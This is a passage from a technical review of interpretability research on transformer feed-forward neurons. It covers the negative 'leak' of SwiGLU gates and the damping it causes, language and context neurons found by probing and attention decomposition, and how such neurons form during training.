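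Removing the leak eliminated the damping and the cancellation in both models. The Qwen result is an average of three runs that agreed closely, while Llama had only one run. Removing the leak raised the loss by 0.165 nats in Qwen and 0.341 in Llama relative to the controls. On separate validation text, the gaps were still narrowing when training ended, so longer training might have reduced the increase further.

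Co-writing also fell to less than half of the control value. More than one part of the models' computation apparently changed, so we can't attribute the whole loss to the missing contraction.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan learned much less from removing the leak all at once, without further training. All ten gated models stopped working as language models, with losses from 3.9 to 13.3 nats. But the models also broke when the researchers removed a comparable amount of activation from open gates, so the damage isn't specific to the leak. The damping, however, dropped almost to zero when they removed the leak, while it stayed at 63% to 103% of its original value when they removed activation from open gates.

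In a gentler test, the smaller half of all gate values was set to zero. Most of these values came from closed gates. The models still worked, with loss rising by 0.06 to 0.35 nats, and the average damping fell to between 74% and 89% of its original value. Removing enough open activations to raise the loss by the same amount left the damping almost unchanged.

Two public conversions of Llama-2-7B to ReLU gates, ReluLLaMA-7B and ProSparse-7B, show that a large model can work well without the leak. Their average damping was only 11% of the original model's, and their losses were 2.10 and 2.15 nats, compared with 2.02 for the original. Their strengthening neurons remained after the conversion, but with ReLU they contribute exactly zero when the gate is closed. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the gates, because retraining also involved imitating another model in one case, and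 instruction data and a penalty on active neurons in the other.

Models trained from scratch without the leak reach nearly the same loss as models trained with it. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained models with 51 million parameters on one billion tokens, with two runs for each version of the gate. Without the leak, average damping was 32% of the SwiGLU level, and the loss was 3.439, compared with 3.441 with the leak. A pair of models with 125 million parameters, trained on 12 billion tokens, had losses of 2.986 and 2.992. None of these small models showed cancellation between layers, even with the leak, so these results are evidence only about damping.

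The small models also differed in their weights. With the normal SiLU, 79% of the neurons in the middle layers of the 51-million-parameter models were strengthening, compared with about 45% without the leak. In the larger pair, the shares were 78% and 23%. The alignment between linear input and output weights that defines conditional enrichment may therefore depend partly on the negative side of the gate. However, these shares classify neurons only by the sign of the cosine, and the typical cosines were far below 0.5, so it is uncertain how much this applies to the clear conditional enrichment neurons of large models.

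### Models that don't follow the pattern

OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, has leaky gates and measurable damping, but its layers don't cancel on average because attention and co-writing are stronger. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, another mixture of experts, deviates further. In its middle layers, 74% of gates are closed and 78% of neurons are strengthening. These neurons contract random directions slightly, by 6.5% on average, but subtracting the previous layer's entire output hardly changes what the feed-forward part writes along it (D = −0.013). The outputs of all neighbouring layers point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.187 in the middle layers.

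A small change along the previous layer's output did produce damping in gpt-oss-20b, so the effect of a small change doesn't predict the effect of removing the whole output. The model's neurons also differ from ordinary SwiGLU neurons. They add 1 to the linear input reading before multiplying it by the gate value, for example. Dam and Gopalakrishnan don't establish whether this design causes the difference in damping.

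Phi-3-mini is an exception only in the raw data. The cosine between its neighbouring outputs was +0.083, but it fell to −0.052 once the researchers removed the shared component and the outlier coordinates. GPT-2 is a real exception because, although it damps the previous layer's output, attention and co-writing add more in that output's direction than the damping removes.

Ungated models produce damping in a different way. If an ungated neuron has input weight w and activation function f, its response to a small change r in the input is

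f′(w · x) × (w · r) × d

where f′ is the slope of f. In a gated neuron, the value of the activation function multiplies the linear input, and that value is negative for every closed gate. In an ungated neuron, only the slope matters. GELU's slope is negative only for readings below about −0.75, and it never falls below −0.13, so a neuron with aligned weights contracts what it reads very little. ReLU's slope is never negative. An active neuron can contract the stream much more strongly if its output weight opposes its input weight.

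Pythia-160m works this way, with a typical input-output cosine of −0.36 and stronger damping than most of the gated models. This may help explain why GPT-2 and Pythia have so many neurons with opposed input and output weights in early layers, while gated models have so many with aligned weights. The two designs can produce a similar contraction with opposite weight alignments. Models don't generally need this contraction, though, since OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, doesn't damp the previous layer's output at all.

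### Negative readings and grammar

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) report in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* that the negative range can also carry specific information. They studied neurons whose readings have an unusual distribution. For each neuron, they collected the readings that enter the activation function, which in gated models are the gate readings, and scaled them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then measured the Wasserstein distance to a normal distribution, which is the amount of probability that has to be moved to make the two distributions match, multiplied by how far it moves. The neurons with the largest distances tend to give very different readings for similar inputs.

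In a gated model, setting only the negative readings of these neurons to zero makes each one output nothing when its gate is closed and leaves it unchanged when the gate is open. Doing this to 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B; Qwen3 8B required 5%. Doing the same to random neurons had a much smaller effect.

Kong and colleagues tested whether the damage was specific to grammar by using pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. The model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical one. Silencing the closed gates of the 1% most unusual neurons caused a large drop in accuracy. As a control, they silenced enough of the least unusual neurons to cause the same increase in perplexity, which required 40% of the neurons in Llama. This left grammar largely intact.

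The pattern was reversed on eight tests of reasoning, reading comprehension and general knowledge. The control raised Llama's error rate by about 11 percentage points on average, while silencing the unusual neurons raised it by about 4. The one exception was TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions. This reversal makes it unlikely that the unusual neurons are more important for everything.

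The damage to grammar was greatest in early layers. Silencing the chosen neurons in Llama's first four layers alone increased errors by 20% on words such as "ever" that normally need a negative context. At the level of individual tokens, Kong and colleagues found more damage to determiners, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation than to nouns and verbs.

Neuron 5176 in an early layer of Pythia 1.4B shows how a neuron can distinguish two inputs even when both readings are negative. In a search for pairs of tokens that were similar as inputs but received very different readings, most of the top ten pairs involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". Both readings were negative in eight of these pairs. Because GELU's output approaches zero for very negative readings, a slightly negative reading can give an output of −0.17 while a very negative one gives almost zero, whereas ReLU would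 give zero for both.

Pythia has no gates, so this example doesn't show how a gated neuron uses the same range. In a gated neuron, the small gate value multiplies the linear input, which may carry a different meaning. Setting the closed side to zero also removes the neuron's average output at those tokens, so some of the damage could come from losing a constant that later layers rely on rather than from losing information about grammar.

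### Useful computation or side effect?

Trained models clearly use the negative side of the gate. The grammar experiments are the best evidence, because intervening on a very small set of neurons caused a specific kind of damage that much larger interventions did not. Gradually removing the leak from Qwen and Llama also made them perform worse, which supports the same conclusion, although they had only 118 million tokens to recover, far fewer than in a full pretraining run.

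It is much less clear that a model needs the leak at all. The small models trained without it did not learn measurably worse, but Dam and Gopalakrishnan note that they could not have detected a difference below about 0.01 nats. SwiGLU's advantage over a ReLU gate in Shazeer's comparison was roughly 0.01 nats, so they would have missed a benefit of that size.

Another experiment with the small models tested whether training aims for a certain amount of damping. Quadrupling the leak, from half its normal size to double, increased the average damping by a factor of about 2.3, while the share of closed gates fell from about 78% to 58%. If the damping were purely a side effect that training ignored, we might expect it to rise about fourfold. If the model needed a fixed amount, it should have stayed about the same. The result lies in between, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan had decided before training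 to draw no conclusion from a result in that range.

The general contraction and the specific uses of the negative range probably need different explanations. The contraction results from having many strengthening neurons with closed gates, whether or not it helps prediction. Once it exists, the rest of the model can adapt to it, so removing it later causes damage even if a model trained without it would have done equally well. Likewise, trained models needed large positive gate values, but newly trained ones could largely do without them. The grammar results suggest that individual neurons can also use the negative range to separate inputs. Only a small minority may do this, since silencing the closed gates of random neurons had little effect on grammar.

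Researchers could settle part of the question with a larger comparison. They would have to train two models from scratch, one with the leak and one without, for long enough that the normal model shows clear cancellation between layers. If the model without the leak reached the same loss and grammar accuracy, neither the contraction nor the use of negative gate values would be necessary. If it built up damping through open weakening neurons instead, as Pythia does without gates, that would suggest the contraction itself is useful.

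## Neurons that respond to the language or topic of the text

The word "return" is a keyword in Go code and an ordinary verb in English prose. A neuron that responds to it only in Go code is conditional in the broad sense. Most of the detailed evidence on such neurons comes from GPT-2 and Pythia, which have no gates.

### Imposing a condition without a gate

The residual stream is a sum of parts, so a neuron's dot product with it is the sum of its dot products with each part. If one part represents the current token and another represents the context, the neuron's reading is a token score plus a context score. GPT-2 and Pythia also add a bias, a fixed number that the earlier formulas left out and that acts as a threshold when it is negative.

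Suppose the right token and the right context each contribute 1, and the bias is −1.5. When both are present, their sum of 2 exceeds the threshold of 1.5, so a ReLU neuron outputs 0.5. When only one is present, the sum of 1 is below the threshold and the neuron outputs 0. The table compares this neuron with a gated one that receives the context score through its gate and the token score through its linear input.

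| Token score | Context score | Threshold neuron (ReLU) | Gated neuron (SiLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.73 |

The main weakness of adding, shown in the fourth row, is that a high enough token score makes up for a missing context. In the gated neuron, a context score of zero blocks any token. The threshold neuron also can't subtract its output weight, which the gated neuron does in the last row. Once the sum is above the threshold, a stronger context adds the same amount whatever the token is, whereas in the gated neuron it multiplies the token's effect.

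The threshold therefore has to be higher than either score can get alone, but lower than their sum. This is easy for short phrases such as "social security", an example from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). The current token provides the evidence for "security", and an attention head that attends to the previous token provides the evidence for "social". Each word is either present or absent, so the combined score is clearly higher for the phrase than for other text. But the evidence that a text is in French comes from many small clues, so the context score is gradual and the boundary is blurred.

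GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, which softens the threshold. In the example, GELU gives 0.35 when both scores are present and −0.15 when one is missing. With numbers four times as large (scores of 4 and a bias of −6), the outputs would be 1.95 and −0.05. Large input weights combined with a strongly negative bias therefore make the threshold sharper. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the length of each neuron's input weight vector by its bias and found that this combination is most pronounced in the early layers, which also contain many neurons for two-word phrases. They treat the combination as a sign of superposition, which requires sharp thresholds to keep overlapping features apart.

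Most of these phrase neurons also respond to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in layer 1 of the smallest Pythia model activates on "prime factors", but across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Three such neurons can still identify "social security" almost perfectly when they activate together, because the other phrases they respond to don't overlap.

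### Searching for context neurons with sparse probes

Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the language or type of a text might be important enough for a model to have a neuron dedicated to it. To find such neurons, they used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the text from the activations of at most k neurons. With k = 1, this method identifies the single neuron that best predicts the property.

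They first selected the neurons in each layer whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the property. They then either searched for the provably best set of k neurons, which is feasible only for small k, or trained a probe on many neurons and repeatedly dropped those with the smallest coefficients. They evaluated each probe on new texts by its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it detects.

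The study probed seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 properties. The properties related to context included the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of files from GitHub, and the part of Pythia's training corpus that a document came from. A context applies to a whole passage, so the probes used each neuron's average activation over the passage.

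A neuron's average activation on French text doesn't show whether it responds to French in general or only to French nouns, so the researchers recorded the best neurons' activations on every token and compared each token's average activation across contexts. Neuron 3108 in layer 6 of the one-billion-parameter model activates on "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages with the same keyword. The researchers also present a neuron for French, one for documents from the US patent office, and 21 further examples. Most such neurons were in the middle layers.

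The largest differences are on tokens that several contexts share, so Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the neurons help distinguish the different uses of a token. A context neuron may do this in two ways. With a high threshold, it responds only to certain tokens in the right context. If the threshold were 0.5 in the example above, the context alone would be enough to activate the neuron, and at nearly every token it would signal to later layers that the text is Go code.

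To test whether the models use these neurons, the researchers fixed one neuron's activation at zero throughout each text. This clearly increased the loss in the neuron's own context and hardly changed it elsewhere. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing a single neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with about 524,000 neurons, the increase was only 0.2%. The larger model may have other neurons with a similar function, or it may divide French into narrower features. The researchers found examples of such splitting for other properties, but we can't tell from this experiment alone which explanation is right.

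### Where the neurons depart from their labels

Many of the code neurons do not activate on code comments. The French neuron also activates on French names and words strongly associated with France when they appear in text in other languages. Gurnee and colleagues argue that such exceptions fit the neurons' role. Comments are written in ordinary language, so a neuron that separates a word's meaning in code from its everyday meaning should not activate on them.

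The French names also look like the fourth row of the table, in which the token provides enough evidence without support from the context. If so, the neuron should respond much more weakly to neutral tokens around the name. Tokens after the name may also receive some evidence from it through attention, so a fair test would have to separate the two sources.

It is very hard to prove that a neuron responds to only one context. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The probing data contained so much ordinary text that the other activations barely affected the score. Most of these were on section headings, so the neuron's label was too narrow. A neuron for French could likewise also respond to something so rare that no random sample would contain it.

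### Context neurons in separately trained models

A context neuron could be an accident of one model's random starting weights. In their 2024 study of GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens through five models with the same design and training data but different starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most strongly, then averaged the four correlations.

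With tens of thousands of candidates, some high correlations will occur by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the activations within each layer, and subtracted the resulting correlation from the original. They called a neuron universal if the remainder was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

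These few include context neurons, which activate on particular kinds of text. The study shows 30 of them, many of which activate on any text that isn't in English. Others respond to medical abstracts, or to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. For a model trained mostly on English, "not English" may be a more useful category than any single foreign language, since knowing that a text isn't in English rules out most of the vocabulary.

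Universal neurons also tend to have strongly negative biases. Their activations are usually negative and occasionally very positive, as expected of neurons that respond only when there is enough evidence. Training produces some of the same context neurons from different starting points, but the five models shared their data and design, so the comparison can't show that a model from another family would have them too.

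### How the context reaches the neuron

Probing can locate a context neuron, but it doesn't explain where the context score comes from. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) derives the score from the weights for the first layer of GPT-2 Small.

An attention layer consists of several heads. At each position, a head gives a weight to every position up to the current one and outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens there. It calculates the weights with a softmax, which takes e to the power of a score for each position and divides by the sum over all these positions so that the weights add up to 1. This sum, the softmax denominator, depends on every word up to the current position, so strictly speaking no word has a fixed effect of its own.

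In the first layer, a score depends on the current token and position, the earlier token and the earlier token's position. Gibson's derivation has four steps:

1. **Separate position from content.** Approximate each score as a position part plus a token part. Because e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b, the weight on position i becomes pos(i) × content(x_i) / D. Here pos(i) is the weight the position would get if all tokens were identical, content(x_i) is a factor for the token x_i at that position, and D is the sum of pos × content over all positions. This approximation typically moves about 5% of a head's attention to different positions.
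2. **Treat D as a constant.** D is a weighted average of the content factors. If a head spreads its attention widely and cares little about which tokens it sees, the average hardly changes from one text to the next.
3. **Measure D once.** Run the model on a single "calibration text" with a normal share of very common words, and record D for each head.
4. **Add up the words.** With D fixed, each token in the vocabulary makes a fixed contribution to a neuron's reading, apart from the weight of its position.

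The second step works because averaging over many tokens reduces random variation, as in an opinion poll. If tokens were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the typical deviation of D would be the spread of the content factors times the square root of the sum of the squared position weights. This is a twentieth of that spread for a head that attends evenly to 400 tokens, and the full spread for a head that attends to only one position, since nothing is averaged.

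Real tokens aren't independent, so Gibson measured D in 1,000 web texts. Six of the 12 first-layer heads, whose attention falls off slowly with distance, had fairly stable values of D. The three that varied most respond to very common words such as "the", whose frequency differs between texts. Programming code gave unusual values in two of them.

These six heads look at similar stretches of text, so Gibson gave them one shared set of position weights. Their combined contribution to neuron j is then approximately

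Σ_i pos(i) × c_j(x_i)

where the contribution of a token t is

c_j(t) = Σ_h content_h(t) × (v_h(t) · w_j) / (D_h × s)

In this formula, h runs over the six heads, v_h(t) is the vector that head h writes for token t, w_j is the neuron's input weight, and s is the factor the model divides the stream by to rescale it. The current token is always "the", and its position is always halfway through the longest text the model can take.

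The context score is therefore a weighted average of word scores. If all positions had equal weight, a word with a score of 5 would add only 0.01 if it occurred once in 500 tokens. If every tenth token had that score, together they would add 0.5. This fits the idea that a neuron recognises French or legal prose from many small clues, without needing any single decisive word.

### The neurons Gibson found

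A neuron is sensitive to context if many words can strongly affect it. Gibson ranked the vocabulary by the absolute size of each word's contribution to a neuron and kept the neuron if the 20th largest contribution was above 5.0. Gibson chose this cutoff only to select at least 100 neurons. Using the 20th value instead of the largest excludes neurons that depend on only a few words.

Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Its largest positive contributions include "favour", "whilst", "NHS" and "Melbourne", and its largest negative ones include "favor", "gotten", "Texas" and "mom". Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious texts, election polls, role-playing games or program code.

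Neuron 704 did not activate on the calibration text. The calibration text contributes only six numbers, one denominator for each head, and everything else comes from the weights. The method can therefore find neurons for topics the text never mentions. All the experiments together took less than ten minutes on one modest graphics card.

The labels are less certain than the word lists. The language model DeepSeek-R1 named the neurons from their top 50 words and discarded those dominated by meaningless word fragments. It labelled neuron 254 "Crime and Public Events", but the list includes "suspect" and "knife" alongside "told", "Saturday", "football", "concert" and "reportedly", so "local news reporting" would fit at least as well. Gibson also left out several neurons that seemed to encode offensive stereotypes, so the published list doesn't cover everything the layer detects.

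To test the formula, Gibson ran the model on 1,000 web texts with "the" inserted as the current token at each position, and measured what the six heads contributed to each selected neuron. The median correlation with the prediction was 0.95, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%. A correlation of 0.95 alone would leave about 10% unexplained, so the predictions are also somewhat too high or too low overall. For example, the formula consistently underestimated the contribution to a neuron that responds to religious texts when the text was the Bible, which has an unusual share of very common words.

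This test covers only the context score. The neuron's final activation also depends on the current token, the other six heads and the bias. The method is also hard to extend to the models in which sparse probing found context neurons. Pythia uses rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors that determine the attention scores by an amount that depends on position. A head may therefore attend more to one word than another at some distances and less at others, so these scores no longer split neatly into a position part and a token part. The Go neuron is also in layer 6, where the stream already contains the output of earlier neurons. Its context score could still be a sum of word scores, but nobody has derived it from the weights.

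### Language neurons in gated models

In gated models, most research has concerned neurons that are specific to one language. The usual starting point is a measure by Tang and colleagues called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each neuron, it takes the share of tokens on which the neuron is active in each language and rescales these shares so that they add up to 1. If p_k is the rescaled share for language k, the score is

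−Σ_k p_k × log p_k

A neuron with a low score is active mainly in one or two languages. For example, a neuron that is active on 40% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each of six other languages scores 0.62, while a neuron equally active in all seven has the maximum score of 1.95. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) selects the neurons with the lowest 1% to 5% of scores, after excluding those that are rarely active in any language.

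Studies such as *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) count a neuron as active when its activation function outputs a value above zero, which in a gated neuron means the gate is open. LAPE then measures how often the gate is open in each language. It does not account for the linear input or differences between closed gates.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) corrects the second of these omissions by comparing the full distribution of a neuron's gate values between languages, including the negative ones. For each neuron, it splits seven languages into the two groups whose distributions overlap least. It then selects the neurons with the least overlap between groups. A neuron can therefore be assigned to one language or several.

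To test the selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers replaced their gate values on all text with the average value from the other languages. The loss rose by an average of 1.20 in the target language and 0.006 in other languages. The selection favours neurons whose values differ a lot between languages, so this replacement changes their values by a large amount. As a control, the researchers shifted the gate values of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations, which raised the loss by 0.013 in both the target language and the others.

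Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons have a negative average gate value on English text, so a method that selects neurons with open gates would miss them. Replacing the neurons that LAPE and a later variant assign to English did not measurably harm the model's English, but replacing the newly selected ones raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47.

The two kinds of English neuron also had different effects on the language of the output. The researchers tried to switch the model from English to another language by setting its English neurons to their average values in other languages and the target language's neurons to their usual values in that language. This worked in 75% of cases with the English neurons that had negative averages, but in only 15% with the positive ones. Switching to English worked in 96% of cases with the positive neurons and 71% with the negative ones.

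Some of these negative neurons have gates that are closed on English text and open on text in the other languages. These would be the gated counterpart of the GPT-2 neurons that activate on all non-English text. Others have gates that are mostly closed in every language but take different values in English. In these neurons, the small negative gate values carry the information about language, as in the grammar experiments of Kong and colleagues.

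About 93% of the neurons that the method assigned to Chinese also belonged to another language, most often Japanese. Replacing 232 neurons shared by these two languages raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. Looking only for single-language neurons would therefore miss most of the model's neurons for Chinese.

### What the gate and the product each reveal

The same study repeated the selection using the product of the gate value and the linear input reading. Gate values were positive on about 25% of tokens, with large differences between languages. The product was positive on about 50% of tokens in every language, so how often it was positive no longer distinguished the languages.

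Selecting neurons by the product instead of the gate value made LAPE much worse at finding neurons specific to one language. In Llama, the neurons it selected by gate value did 22.8 times as much damage to their own language as to the others, compared with 4.5 times for those it selected by the product. For the distribution-based method, the ratio fell less sharply, from 274 to 194. The product therefore still contains information about the language, but in the size and spread of its values instead of their sign.

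We would expect this if the language mainly controlled the gate while other properties of the text determined the sign of the linear input. But the method doesn't use output weights, so the neurons it finds could belong to any of the six classes based on angles. Computing those angles for the published language neurons would show how often the broad and narrow senses of "conditional" apply to the same neurons.

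Changing neurons and measuring the damage to each language also gives stronger evidence of language specificity than comparing the neurons' activity across languages. *CRANE* (2026) therefore defines a set of neurons as specific to a language only if changing the set harms that language disproportionately. Such sets usually contain many neurons. When Arora and colleagues traced how a model produces antonyms in several languages, they found many language-specific neurons throughout the layers, including some that perfectly distinguished Arabic from the other languages, but no single neuron that controlled the output language.

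The location of language neurons may depend on how a model was trained. Tang and colleagues found them mostly in the first and last layers. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) found them mainly in the last layers of models that had additional training to follow instructions. The paper suggests that this training merges the early, language-specific processing into a representation that all languages share.

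### Programming languages and subject areas

LAPE also works for programming languages. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) used it to select about 400 neurons per language in Llama-based models. This was the average number that passed the chosen thresholds, and the researchers selected that many for every language to make comparisons fair, so it isn't a count of how many such neurons exist.

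Subject areas seem to involve broader and more overlapping groups of neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that contributed most to one task, then measured accuracy on other tasks. Accuracy fell 2.6 to 12.9 times as much on tasks from the same domain as on tasks from other domains. The tests removed between the top 0.05% and the top 5% of contributing neurons, and the difference between domains shrank as more neurons were removed.

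*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) tried to separate a text's topic from its "archetype", a general pattern such as a tipping point that can occur in any field. When the researchers silenced the topic neurons, the model could still name the archetype but not the topic. Silencing the archetype neurons had the opposite effect, and silencing the same number of random neurons changed nothing.

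The paper's description of the neurons doesn't support its conclusion that the model stores archetypes in neurons of their own. Each set contains 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the model, and the great majority contribute to several topics or patterns. The result is better evidence that the model represents different topics with different combinations of shared neurons. The researchers also silenced the neurons both while the model read the text and while it answered, so the neurons could be needed to recognise the topic, to name it, or both.

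None of these results on subject areas identifies an individual neuron like the Go neuron in Pythia, whose activations the researchers checked token by token. The next section returns to ungated models, where researchers have tracked neurons that respond to German text through training.

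## How conditional neurons form during training

Before training, a model's weights are random, so almost every neuron is in the orthogonal output class, with its three weights nearly at right angles to each other. Training can turn such a neuron into a conditional enrichment neuron without moving the gate, just by bringing the linear input and output weights within 60° of each other, for example by turning each 15° towards the other.

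A neuron's gate weight vector may well move during training, but the angles in the finished model wouldn't reveal it, since the vector can turn a long way and remain nearly orthogonal to the neuron's other two weight vectors. To find out when a neuron acquires a condition, researchers have to check what it responds to at successive points in training. They have done this in detail for an ungated neuron that detects German text.

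### The German neuron in Pythia

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Its developers published 154 checkpoints of its weights, saved at the start of training, after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. If Quirke and colleagues numbered these checkpoints in order, checkpoint 10 is step 512 and checkpoint 30 is step 20,000.

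At each checkpoint, researchers trained a one-neuron probe on every neuron in the model, using 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English text from the European Parliament. Almost 2% of the model's neurons (229) reached an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most of these became good German detectors around checkpoint 10, and most were no longer good detectors by checkpoint 15.

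Neuron 669 in layer 3 was an exception. Its F1 score reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30, the highest of any neuron. To measure its importance, the researchers fixed its activation at its average value on English text. This raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, but by more than 10% at checkpoint 100. The neuron could therefore detect German long before the model depended on it.

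Most of the other 228 neurons had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. This could be because many neurons carry the same information, so removing one does little harm. Quirke and colleagues report the effects of removing these neurons one at a time, which can't rule this out. But redundancy among these neurons doesn't fit the timing well, since most of them had stopped detecting German by checkpoint 15, and removing neuron 669 still had almost no effect at checkpoint 20.

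The same pattern had appeared in image classifiers, where some neurons respond to a single class early in training and later stop. According to Quirke and colleagues, those neurons did matter for a time, because removing them did increasing harm at first and less later. It is unclear why Pythia briefly develops so many German detectors that it hardly uses.

### A circuit made of existing parts

Neuron 669 affects predictions directly, through what its output weight adds to the token scores, and indirectly, through its effect on later layers. Quirke and colleagues measured the direct effect by removing the neuron while holding all later layers at their normal activations. They then did the reverse to measure the indirect effect.

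They found that neuron 669 directly raises the scores of common German tokens and hardly changes those of common English ones. Its indirect effect is also large, partly because some neurons in later layers continue common German three-token sequences (trigrams) only when neuron 669 is active. These later neurons are therefore conditional in the broad sense.

To study how this dependence developed, the researchers collected 189 trigrams that the model predicted much worse without neuron 669, mainly because of the neuron's indirect effect. They placed each trigram after 20 random common German tokens, so that the model had little else to base its prediction on. The model learned almost all of the trigrams around checkpoint 10, when the German detectors appeared, and improved only slightly afterwards. Removing neuron 669 hardly affected these predictions until about checkpoint 30. The effect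 then grew gradually until removing the neuron more than doubled the loss on the trigrams.

Quirke and colleagues call this a second-order circuit because it connects two parts that the model had already learned separately. They selected trigrams for which the neuron mattered, which explains some of the late dependence. It can't explain all of the growth, because the effect on ordinary German text also grew.

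Puzzlingly, the model didn't get noticeably better at the trigrams as it came to depend on the neuron. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the connection reduces interference from superposition. A neuron that continues a German trigram might also respond weakly to unrelated text, and requiring a signal that the text is German would prevent this. If that is right, much of the benefit should appear in text that isn't German, where the trigram neurons would otherwise add noise, so a test on German trigrams could miss it. Comparing how strongly the trigram neurons respond to English text before and after the connection forms would help test this explanation.

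It's also uncertain whether the joint appearance around checkpoint 10 is specific to these neurons. The model's general ability to predict English and German improved sharply at the same time, while the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was still rising from its low initial value. The researchers suggest that this warm-up may partly explain the jump. The slow growth of the connection is harder to explain this way because it continued long after the warm-up.

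### Weight alignment in gated models

For gated models, the available training histories describe whole layers instead of single neurons. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured changes over training in the damping of the previous layer's output, the co-writing, and the alignment of linear input and output weights. They used published checkpoints of three gated models and one ungated model, and averaged over the same range of early and middle layers as in their other measurements.

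| Model | Training covered | Damping, first and last | Range of co-writing | Median cosine of input and output weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion to 3 trillion tokens | 0.004, 0.304 | 0.120 to 0.175 | falls to −0.301, ends at 0.038 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 105 billion to 3 trillion | −0.016, 0.145 | 0.114 to 0.164 | rises from 0.170 to 0.362 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 41 billion to 5.1 trillion | −0.033, 0.118 | 0.176 to 0.219 | rises from −0.024 to 0.199 |
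| Pythia-160m (no gates) | about 2 billion to 300 billion | 0.023, 0.361 | 0.115 to 0.160 | ends at −0.362 |

In all four models, damping grew from almost nothing while co-writing changed little. Layers begin to cancel part of each other's output when damping exceeds co-writing and attention combined. In OLMo-1B, this happened between 64 billion and 129 billion tokens, as damping rose from 0.122 to 0.156 and co-writing fell from 0.126 to 0.122. In OLMoE, damping was still lower than the other two combined after 5.1 trillion tokens.

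OLMo-1B's weights first moved in the opposite direction from where they ended up. The outputs of neighbouring layers first began to oppose each other after 33 to 64 billion tokens. By then, the median cosine between linear input and output weights had fallen to its lowest value, −0.301, so the typical neuron wrote clearly against what it read. At this stage, the feed-forward parts offset a random change in their input by 11.2% on average. The weakening neurons with open gates produced nearly all of this offset, as in the ungated Pythia.

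Over the rest of training, the median cosine rose to just above zero. The contribution of strengthening neurons with closed gates grew from 0.008 to 0.165, while the contribution of the open gates stayed at about 0.074. By 3 trillion tokens, strengthening neurons with closed gates accounted for 71% of the damping of the previous layer's output.

The many conditional depletion neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found in the middle layers of OLMo-1B may be left over from the early phase. Their output directions could have come to oppose their linear input directions early on and stayed that way, but neither study traced these neurons through training.

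TinyLlama seems to have developed differently. Its weights were already aligned at the first published checkpoint, and closed gates provided most of the damping from then on. But that checkpoint comes after 105 billion tokens, by which time OLMo-1B had passed its lowest point, so TinyLlama could have gone through a similar phase earlier. The damping also rose by 0.065 between 2 and 2.5 trillion tokens, compared with at most 0.025 between any other two neighbouring checkpoints, and the model's developers report a data-loading issue in that period. Dam and Gopalakrishnan therefore draw their conclusion about training from OLMo-1B and Pythia.

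In the gated models, alignment and the damping from closed gates rose together. Better-aligned neurons automatically contract the stream more when their gates are closed, so this joint rise isn't independent evidence that one process drives both.

### Does the leak cause the alignment?

Checkpoints can show when weights align, but not why. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's small models, which have 51 million parameters and were trained from scratch, provide some causal evidence. In one run with the normal SiLU, the strengthening neurons had an average cosine of 0.136 after 120 million tokens, whereas random weights would give about 0.035 at this model width. The average reached 0.196 by 500 million tokens and was the same at one billion, so most of the alignment formed early.

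The researchers also changed how the models handled negative gate values. These values affect both the model's output and the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to compute how to change each weight. They removed the negative values from the output, the gradient, both or neither, and did two training runs for each of these four kinds of model.

| Negative gate values in the output | In the gradient | Median cosine of u and d | Loss |
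|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.146, 0.151 | 3.444, 3.437 |
| removed | removed | −0.018, −0.013 | 3.440, 3.438 |
| kept | removed | −0.005, 0.014 | 3.484, 3.493 |
| removed | kept | 0.008, 0.005 | 3.764, 3.809 |

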